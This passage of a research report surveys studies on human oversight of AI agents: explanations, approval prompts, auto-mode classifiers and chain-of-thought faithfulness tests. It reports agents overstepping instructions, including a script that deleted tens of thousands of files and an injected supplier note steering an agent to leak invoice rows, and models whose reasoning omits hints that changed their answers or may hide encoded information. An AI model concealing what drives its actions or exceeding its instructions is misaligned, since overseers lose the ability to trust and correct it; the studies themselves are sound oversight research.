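After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the full chains of thought. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answers, and participants were mistaking plausibility for causal faithfulness.

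Participants judged answers more accurately when they rated the chain of thought as unhelpful than when they rated it as helpful. When they rated it as unhelpful, they judged only 35.6% of the answers to be correct, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. When they rated it as helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers to be correct, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. Most of the answers whose chains they rated unhelpful were wrong. Bad reasoning seems to have served as a warning, much as contradictions did for Theta's users, and a polished argument for the answer removes that warning.

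In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can spot a particular mistake in a chain of thought. They planted the mistakes themselves so that they would know where each one was. Each of the 800 participants saw an image with a short description of a situation, then an AI's verdict on whether something in it was morally acceptable and its reasoning for that verdict. The researchers then asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

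Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a planted contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, 39.4% of those with a missing step, and 15.5% of those with no error. So readers do find mistakes when asked to look for them, but most people don't read an explanation that way before approving a proposal.

Missing steps are the bigger practical problem. Park and colleagues examined untampered chains of thought from six models and found that missing steps were by far the most common error, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains. A contradiction or an invented detail appears in the text, but to notice an omission the reader has to know what should have been there. In September, a chain of thought that never mentioned the junctions would have had this flaw. AI checkers only partly solve the problem. The models that Park and colleagues tested on the same task found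 between 30% and 68% of the omissions. Asking the checker a more pointed question raised the figure to 90%, but the checker then also flagged half of the chains that had nothing wrong with them.

People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read reasoning without errors. The experiment can't show whether seeing the reasoning increased their trust, because every participant saw some. Some of the omitted steps may also have seemed too obvious to readers to need stating.

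Participants also reported errors less often when the tone was confident (40.5% of chains) than when it was hedged (50.4%), although their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system hardly changed. These percentages seem to include chains without errors, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms.

The layout of the reasoning can also affect how well people check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people compare six formats for GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. With an ordinary step-by-step chain, participants located the planted error 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct chains. When the model first set out a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct chains. Participants nevertheless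 chose the format with the plan as their favourite most often.

Those percentages come from very small counts. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% is what 2 false alarms in 26 chains would give, and 19.2% is what 5 would give. Participants also saw all six versions of the same problem, some of them correct, and could have found errors by comparing them. The chains averaged only about four steps, so 95.5% is close to a best case. An agent that has worked for hours can leave a far longer record, usually with no correct version to compare it with. The result is still useful because it shows that people's favourite format can be one of the worst for finding mistakes.

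### When explanations helped experts

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 48 workers to inspect 200 images of circuit boards for defects. All the workers saw an AI system's quality score for each board, from 0 to 100. Half also saw a heatmap that coloured the places the system had flagged as possible defects.

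Workers with heatmaps accepted 98.6% of the AI system's correct predictions and overruled 96.9% of its wrong ones, compared with 93.5% and 86.4% for workers without them. Studies in this field rarely find improvement on both measures. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on sound boards and on defective ones, was 96.3% with heatmaps and 88.6% without. Workers with heatmaps were no slower, at about five seconds per image, and 73.1% of them did better than the AI system alone.

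Heatmaps worked here because they made checking easy. Each worker had a picture of a faultless board, so a coloured patch showed them which spot to compare, and a missing component is obvious once someone looks there. Senoner and colleagues emphasise the workers' expertise. But when they repeated the task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, so the ease of checking probably mattered more than the expertise.

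The AI system's accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, with two missed defects and three false alarms. The improvement in overruling wrong predictions is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how people judged the same five images, and a different five might have been harder.

In the second experiment in the same study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those with heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for the others. They accepted more correct predictions (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%), as the car buyers had done when they saw two assessments. Senoner and colleagues say that explanations help people overrule wrong predictions, but this happened only in the factory experiment.

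Heatmaps did help the radiologists. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, but the group with heatmaps raised fewer false alarms about healthy lungs. Even with a heatmap, an X-ray is harder to check than a circuit board, because the heatmap can direct a radiologist to a faint shadow but the radiologist still has to decide what the shadow is.

### Evidence for and against each option

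Miller thinks the problem starts with giving a recommendation. He imagines two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what speaks for and against it. Miller argues that most explainable AI is built like Bluster, to make a recommendation and then defend it. When he described the two friends to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

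In his alternative, which he calls *evaluative AI*, the system shows the evidence for and against each option the person chooses to examine, without recommending one. It may first narrow the options to a few likely ones. A doctor, for example, would see what supports and what contradicts each of several diagnoses.

Miller has two main arguments for this. The first is that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. The second draws on research showing that expert decision-makers tend to pick out a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence about each. An explanation of a recommendation interrupts this process, because a doctor, for example, has to turn from diagnosing the patient to working out why the system gave its answer. He thinks the approach suits infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore, rather than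 every decision.

The first test was favourable. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system based on *weight of evidence*, a statistical measure of how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, it is usually written as

*w* = log [ *P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*) ]

Evidence has positive weight when it is more likely if the hypothesis is true, and negative weight when it is more likely if the hypothesis is false. In an experiment, participants classified house prices as low, medium or high. Those who saw evidence for and against the possible classes were more accurate, and relied less on the AI, than those who saw either a recommendation or an explanation without one. They also underrelied on the AI slightly more than those who saw a recommendation, which is a real drawback when its output is usually right.

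Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result. He gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four individuals, such as age, education and working hours, and asked how likely it was that each earned more than the median income. One of the five groups, the evaluative group, could open the evidence for and against a high income with two buttons. The other four groups saw no AI output, a recommendation, the evidence without buttons, or a recommendation with the evidence.

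He scored the estimates with the Brier score,

(1/*N*) × Σ (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *o*<sub>*i*</sub>)²

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the estimated probability for person *i*, and *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if that person really earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The evaluative group had the worst average, at 0.230, and the group with only a recommendation had the best, at 0.173. People without any help scored 0.200. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the evaluative design made people worse. It does show that they took longer, at about 52 seconds per estimate compared with 41 for people who had a recommendation or no help.

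Fewer than two thirds of the people in the evaluative group opened both sets of evidence every time, so leaving out the recommendation had not solved the attention problem Buçinca and colleagues had identified.

Kornowicz's task was a hard and perhaps unfair test of Miller's idea. The participants were laypeople with no expert intuition to build on. There were only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, which left little to explore. The AI was not much better than the participants, and none of the four kinds of help produced a significant improvement. Le and colleagues' participants had three options to weigh and saw some of the evidence without having to ask for it. Any of these differences could explain the different results, and two experiments are too few to tell which did.

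An AI agent that asks permission to run a command has already made a recommendation, so Miller's approach doesn't directly apply. The two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment are easier to adapt, since an approval prompt could include the best case against the command. The group that saw two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, though the difference may be due to chance. But a model can only raise problems it has detected. If the model in September had overlooked the junctions when it wrote the deletion script, it might well have overlooked them again when it argued against running it.

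## How much time a decision leaves for an explanation

A model needs time to write an argument against running a command, and the person at the prompt needs time to read it and perhaps to check it. The agent usually waits meanwhile. So the delay, or latency, that an explanation adds to a decision has three parts:

*L* = *L*<sub>produce</sub> + *L*<sub>read</sub> + *L*<sub>check</sub>

Producing an explanation often takes little time. A chain of thought already exists when the agent asks for permission, and a model can write a short summary in seconds. Reading takes much longer. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word chain of thought takes eight minutes to read. An agent that asks for 60 approvals an hour leaves a person at most one minute for each, even if they do nothing else. Reading 60 chains of thought of that length would take eight hours for every hour the agent worked.

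A 100-word summary takes 24 seconds to read and leaves 36 seconds for checking. It omits 95% of the text. Most of that may be false starts, but the reader can't tell whether the summary left out anything important. An accurate summary of the September script could have left out the links, and if they weren't in the model's chain of thought, spending eight minutes reading it in full would not have revealed them either.

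The same information can also take more or less time depending on its form. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and then chose again. Compared with no explanation, the second choice took 1.9 times as long with highlighting of the features that most influenced the AI's suggestion, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart of the features, and 4.0 times as long with a written description. People spent about half as long on the second choice when the AI agreed with their first one. This saves time, but it means people give the least scrutiny to errors they share with the AI.

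### Experiments with a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules, and participants had to work out which medicine treated the most symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to its recommendation, which participants could check against the rules. Accepting a wrong or second-best recommendation counted as overreliance.

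In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Half saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each alien. When the second clock ran out, it only turned red and went into negative numbers. In the table, the score gives half credit for a second-best medicine. The first figure in each cell is for people without clocks.

| Help from the AI | Score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
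|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice first, time pressure clearly increased their overreliance. Even so, their scores fell by only three points, compared with fifteen for people working without the AI. Copying mostly correct advice was a reasonable response to time pressure in this task, but it would be a bad way to approve deletion commands, where one wrong acceptance can outweigh hundreds of saved minutes.

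An earlier experiment by the same team found no significant increase (51% to 56%). Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks, and they kept up the faster pace after the clocks were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Similarly, a developer who gets used to approving quickly on a busy day may not slow down on a quiet one. Neither experiment shows what the explanations contributed, because everyone who got advice also got an explanation.

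*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication with experts. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate, with a time limit on half the images. The experts relied more on the AI when time was short. In about 7% of cases, they gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice, and the time limit made these errors larger but not more common. As in the alien study, time pressure harmed overall performance less when people had the AI's help.

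Other studies found the opposite. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people who had less time to reconsider after seeing AI advice usually relied on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on AI support in emergency medicine, also reports that people with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation. These findings may be compatible with the earlier ones if hurried people stay with whatever came first, whether that was the AI's advice or their own answer. That wouldn't explain why overreliance also rose slightly among the alien doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice. If the explanation is roughly right, though, hurried people may approve an agent's proposals too readily, because approval prompts always put the proposal first.

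Taking longer does not guarantee a better decision. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deliberated longer. They also tended to defer to wrong advice more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

### Approval prompts

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agents in production use ask people to approve actions as they come up. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

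A high approval rate proves little by itself, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Anthropic's test of 1,053 paid testers is more informative, because it included a plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This gradual loss of attention is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check to replace the prompts, and the testers had no files of their own to lose, so developers at work may do better. But even if they refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

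Practitioners' own accounts are only slightly more favorable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee, describing a job due in three hours, said "I'm not going to read anything". Some respondents (42.1%) also sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it partway because of time, fatigue or the amount of text.

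Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions with the same care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so ignorance of the danger doesn't seem to be the main problem. The heaviest users may both hear of more incidents and tire of more prompts.

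*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports belong to both groups). More time to decide would have helped little when the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. We can't tell from these numbers how often review works, because people rarely publicly report accidents they prevented.

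If fatigue is the problem, fewer prompts should help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on the ten that a model had flagged, which included all seven overreaching ones. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

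The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants who set them blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on each action individually and 54% for people who saw only flagged actions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when asked. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed the decision. The 40% includes actions blocked by "never" rules, so the low rate can't be due to those rules removing prompts.

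The comparison has weaknesses. Yan later added people to the rules group without random assignment, and some of the overreach was harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. The group asked to approve each action spent about eight seconds on each and still blocked the most overreach, so, at least in short sessions, cutting the number of prompts is not enough.

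### Showing the consequence

An approval prompt usually shows the next command, but the person needs to know what will happen if it runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, but sending the file would be wrong because of the rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

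Their alternative prompt quotes the user's original restriction and states the combined consequence, here that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. A separate monitor assembles the statement from recorded events, without using the agent's account. This is sensible because in 68% of the file accidents where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

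Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Shown in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Details, restriction and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
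| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them around the consequence seems to have reduced unsafe approvals a little further and saved about five seconds, but after statistical adjustment that reduction could easily be zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two prompts. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. The monitor also missed about 11% of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer who trusts the consequence statement has no reason to check for anything it omits.

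Each of the four prompts takes a minute or less, but the extra seconds add up when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and the study's results hold. Over 10,000 requests, replacing the short description with the consequence prompt would stop about 31 more unsafe actions and block nearly 580 more legitimate ones. It would also take 47 more hours, or about an hour and a half per additional unsafe action stopped. If a filter passed on only suspicious requests, so that one in five was unsafe, the extra time would fall to less than five minutes per additional unsafe action stopped.

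### Ways to buy time

When users can undo an action, they can judge it after it runs, as long as they do so before its effects become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the real files untouched until the user accepts them. With YoloFS, the developer in September would have seen tens of thousands of deletions outside the mirror and could have discarded them. However, YoloFS runs on Linux, and the developer was using Windows. On 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect and undo their own changes corrected the problem in eight. In the other three, the agents treated the changes as part of the job, but the user could still reject them from the holding area.

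Ordinary version control gives less protection. Git doesn't track files outside the project or files it is configured to ignore, and an agent can damage the history itself, as the September script did. Of the accidents for which Zhong and colleagues knew whether recovery was possible, 40% caused permanent loss of at least some data.

Undo can't make an agent unread a password or take back an email that someone has opened, so YoloFS still has to ask before the agent reads sensitive files. Undo also only postpones the user's review. At the end of a long session, the user faces one large batch of changes and may accept it as carelessly as they would have accepted the separate commands. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts state whether an action can be undone and save the strongest warnings for actions that can't. This modest step would help without requiring a new file system.

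Another way is to approve a plan instead of each step. One decision then covers dozens of actions, so the person can spend several minutes on it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently do read plans, though many of the rejections may be about what to build rather than about danger. The drawback is that the person gives up control over details the agent settles later. For example, "Rebuild the mirror" was a good plan, but a script the agent wrote while carrying it out caused the harm.

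The third way is to ask only about rare or high-stakes actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, the agent can read files and edit them inside the project without approval. A separate classifier model checks commands and other riskier actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

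This classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. It missed only 6 of the 143 that the testers had refused, so adding their judgement would have gained very little. But an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

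The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes them because a persuasive justification could lead the classifier to allow a dangerous action. The classifier did perform worse in tests that included the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, so the agent's explanations seem to make this classifier's decisions worse.

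People who rely on such a filter don't know what it let through or why. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents and concluded in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they can't see into and have little control over. Even with a good filter, people may make bad decisions about the actions left for them to review. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged every overreaching action, and participants still approved 46% of them.

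A fourth way is to stop the questions altogether. As of June 2026, 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing rules that let the agent run practically any command. This saves the most time, but users no longer make a decision that an explanation could inform.

### The investigator's deadline

An investigator can spend much longer reading. In a 40-hour week, one person can read 300 chains of thought of 2,000 words each, and can return to a passage if a log entry later makes it look suspicious. Investigators can also compare a summary with the full text, which hardly anyone does at an approval prompt, or rerun the model under changed conditions if they have the resources.

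But a reconstruction also has a deadline when someone needs its findings to decide whether to keep a system running. If a company had been running the September agent on a thousand machines, someone would have had to decide on the day of the accident whether to leave it on. Switching it off is usually reversible, so a pause gives investigators time, as a holding area gives a reviewer time, but the company loses the agent's work for every day of the pause.

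The first decisions don't need a full reconstruction. The log showed that the script had followed links, which was enough to justify a temporary ban on scripts that delete whole folders. Deciding when to lift the ban is harder because it depends on whether the model will write such a script again, which the log can't show. The more the ban costs the company, the stronger the pressure to answer before anyone has tested the suspected cause. Companies do publish early, as Anthropic did with a hurried first report on one of the attacks by AI agents in 2026. A company that lifts the ban based on a provisional explanation can still limit the damage if that explanation is wrong by keeping the agent away from files the company can't restore.

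## Whether a model's written reasoning reports the causes of its answer

An investigator with the transcript of an accident will usually look first at the chain of thought, because the model wrote it before acting and it often reads like a list of reasons. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did. The paper disputes this practice, and much of the evidence against it comes from one kind of experiment.

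### The hint test

It is hard to check an explanation against the real cause of an answer, because usually nobody knows the real cause. The hint test gets around this by planting one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
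3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

If the model chose B on its own and C after reading the hint about the professor, the hint is very probably why it chose C. A chain of thought that justifies C only with chemistry leaves out the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

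Young traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who planted biases in prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer credited to an authority. The biases changed models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned only 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to a lack of space.

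Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public. Of 35,856 answers to questions with hints, 10,276 had switched to the hinted option. The faithfulness rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* concludes that Anthropic was wrong to write in several system cards, the reports that accompany new models, that the test no longer worked because recent Claude models hardly used the hints. An automated research system developed at Redwood Research tested 30 models for the paper, including closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All 30 still followed some wrong hints, though the newer Claude models did so less than their predecessors.

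The 30 models also acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference is an artefact, because a right hint only counts if the model got the question wrong without it, and models sometimes get such a question right on a second attempt with no help. Leaving out the questions that a model could sometimes solve by itself reduced the median difference to 19 points. It may also be harder to tell whether a chain of thought depended on a right hint, since sound reasoning leads to the same answer. If the remaining difference is real, influences are harder to see when the answer is right, which is also when people have less reason to look for them.

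In these tests the hint is almost always in the user's message, whereas agents get much of their information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. They asked models questions such as how to vote on resettling refugees and included hints about the user's preferences, such as political leanings. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as a browsing history. In all 15 models, the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the preference came from a tool, even though the wording was identical. It also did so less often when the model had to infer the preference. Tests with exam questions therefore probably overstate how complete agents'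 reasoning is.

### What the reasoning mentions and the answer leaves out

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with each hint. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 93.0% of the chains of thought contained such a word and 0.0% of the answers did. Across all 12 models the averages were about 87.5% and 28.6%. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young sorted 10,506 answers that had followed a hint:

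| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone deciding on a proposal usually sees the answer, perhaps with a short explanation, while an investigator may also have the reasoning. By this count, a reader would have found a trace of the hint in about a third of the cases from the answers alone, and in 88% with the reasoning as well.

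The count is crude because it relies on keywords. For the hint about an automated grader, these were "grader", "scoring" and "evaluation", so a chain of thought that discussed the evaluation of an integral would have counted as a mention. A chain of thought is also much longer than an answer, which makes accidental matches more likely. The counts can't establish Young's suggestion that the models recognise the hint and suppress it in their answers, because the prompt asked the models to select one option, and an answer that does only that will leave out nearly everything. Still, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in 79.9% of its answers, so the gap isn't inevitable.

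The reasoning is not always more informative than the final answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which health questions included a patient's own opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it, which made the influence harder to detect than in the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's final answers, however, cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. An investigator who read only the reasoning could therefore miss the opinion's influence.

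Many investigators don't have the original reasoning, because most of the newest closed models show users only a summary written after the fact. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that such a summary can remove hesitation and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In the test of 30 models, the GPT-5.6 models had one of the worst results. They followed many wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, but the testers saw only summaries, which may have left out mentions of the hints.

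### Disputes over the measurement

The overall rate of 69.7% in *Lie to Me* depends on how the switched answers were judged. Young got that figure by having Claude Sonnet 4 judge all 10,276 of them. A keyword search, followed by a panel of three other models for the unclear cases, gave 82.6% for the same answers. The two methods differ even more on the separate hints.

| The hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
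|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. The keyword search accepts any chain of thought that mentions the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours C, says it will work the problem out itself, and then arrives at C. The keyword search would accept this chain of thought even though the model hasn't said that it relied on the hint.

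Which method is better depends on what the reader wants. A mention may be enough for an investigator, because it gives them a possible cause to test. A reader who takes the chain of thought as a complete account of the causes needs the stricter standard, because they would conclude from this model's reasoning that the professor made no difference.

DeepSeek R1's rate rose from 39% in the 2025 study to 74.8% in Young's, although both supposedly tested the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, and the company serving the model may have updated it. But *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* kept the wording of the 2025 hints and also got a much higher rate than the original study. Claude 3 Opus, a judge from about the time of that study, gave the same transcripts a score close to the original figure, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored them far higher. Nobody has established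 which judge is right, so an apparent improvement in models' reasoning over the years may partly be due to a change in the judges.

I would put little weight on any single percentage here.

Comparisons that one judge makes between models or between hints are safer, though the table shows that these can also change with the method. In all the studies, some influences on the answer never appear in the reasoning.

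### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts an incomplete account as a false one. A model's computation involves so many operations that any text short enough to read has to leave most of them out. They tested their objection mainly on small open-weight models.

Chains of thought that fail the hint test can still pass other tests. One test replaces the whole chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. Another trains the model to unlearn a single step of the reasoning and makes the same check. In some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test passed one of these, so their text had some connection with how the model reached its answer.

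They also had the models answer each question up to 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of several chains would mention the hint. For the model Gemma 3 4B and a professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 chains. The figure is less impressive than it sounds. If each chain mentions the hint with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>16</sup>

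and a *q* of only 13% is enough to bring it to 90%. Hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares hardly benefited from more attempts in the small models. An investigator who can run the model again may find a cause this way (resampling is a more careful version of the idea), but the transcript of an accident contains only one attempt.

Their best evidence comes from swapping chains of thought between prompts. Let *x* be the question and *x*<sub>h</sub> the question with the hint. Let *c* and *c*<sub>h</sub> be the chains that the model wrote for each, and *p* the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions,

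direct effect = *p*(*x*<sub>h</sub>, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*<sub>h</sub>) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

For the direct effect, the prompt includes the hint, but the model continues from the chain it wrote without it. For the indirect effect, the prompt omits the hint, but the model continues from the chain it wrote with the hint, which never mentions it. If the chain had no effect on the answer, the indirect effect would be zero. With the professor's hint, it was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the hint affected the answer through the reasoning.

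This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chains of thought are stories made up to fit an answer, but it doesn't help much with reconstructing what the model did. The driver whose engine died could leave the physics out of the explanation, but not the clutch. The hint in the hint test is like the clutch, because without it the model would have given another answer. An investigator who reads only about the chemistry in the model's reasoning will look for a mistake there.

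The experiments also have weaknesses. The model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint agreed with human readers 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement was high despite these errors because mentions were rare, so a judge that never reported any would probably have agreed with the humans about as often. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first set of tests on chains with no hint-related words and reached the same conclusions.

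No single test catches every kind of failure, and a good score on the hint test wouldn't establish faithfulness either. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that a model may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words describe little of it. The model may also encode information in its word choice that no ordinary reader would notice. Researchers test for the first problem by altering or removing parts of the text, and for the second by paraphrasing the text and checking whether the model does worse.

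### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought can be wrong about why a model did something and still reveal what it did. *Monitorability* is how well a reader of a model's reasoning can predict a property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. It depends partly on who is reading, whereas causal faithfulness depends only on how the text relates to the causes of the output.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) gives an invented example in which a model receives a clue that the answer to a hard problem is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, then wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The dream is a false account of where the numbers came from, but any reader can see that the model didn't solve the problem.

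METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought earlier hint tests were flawed because models could guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, and because the hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing out any reasoning. It therefore used mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and wrote clues of varying difficulty. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

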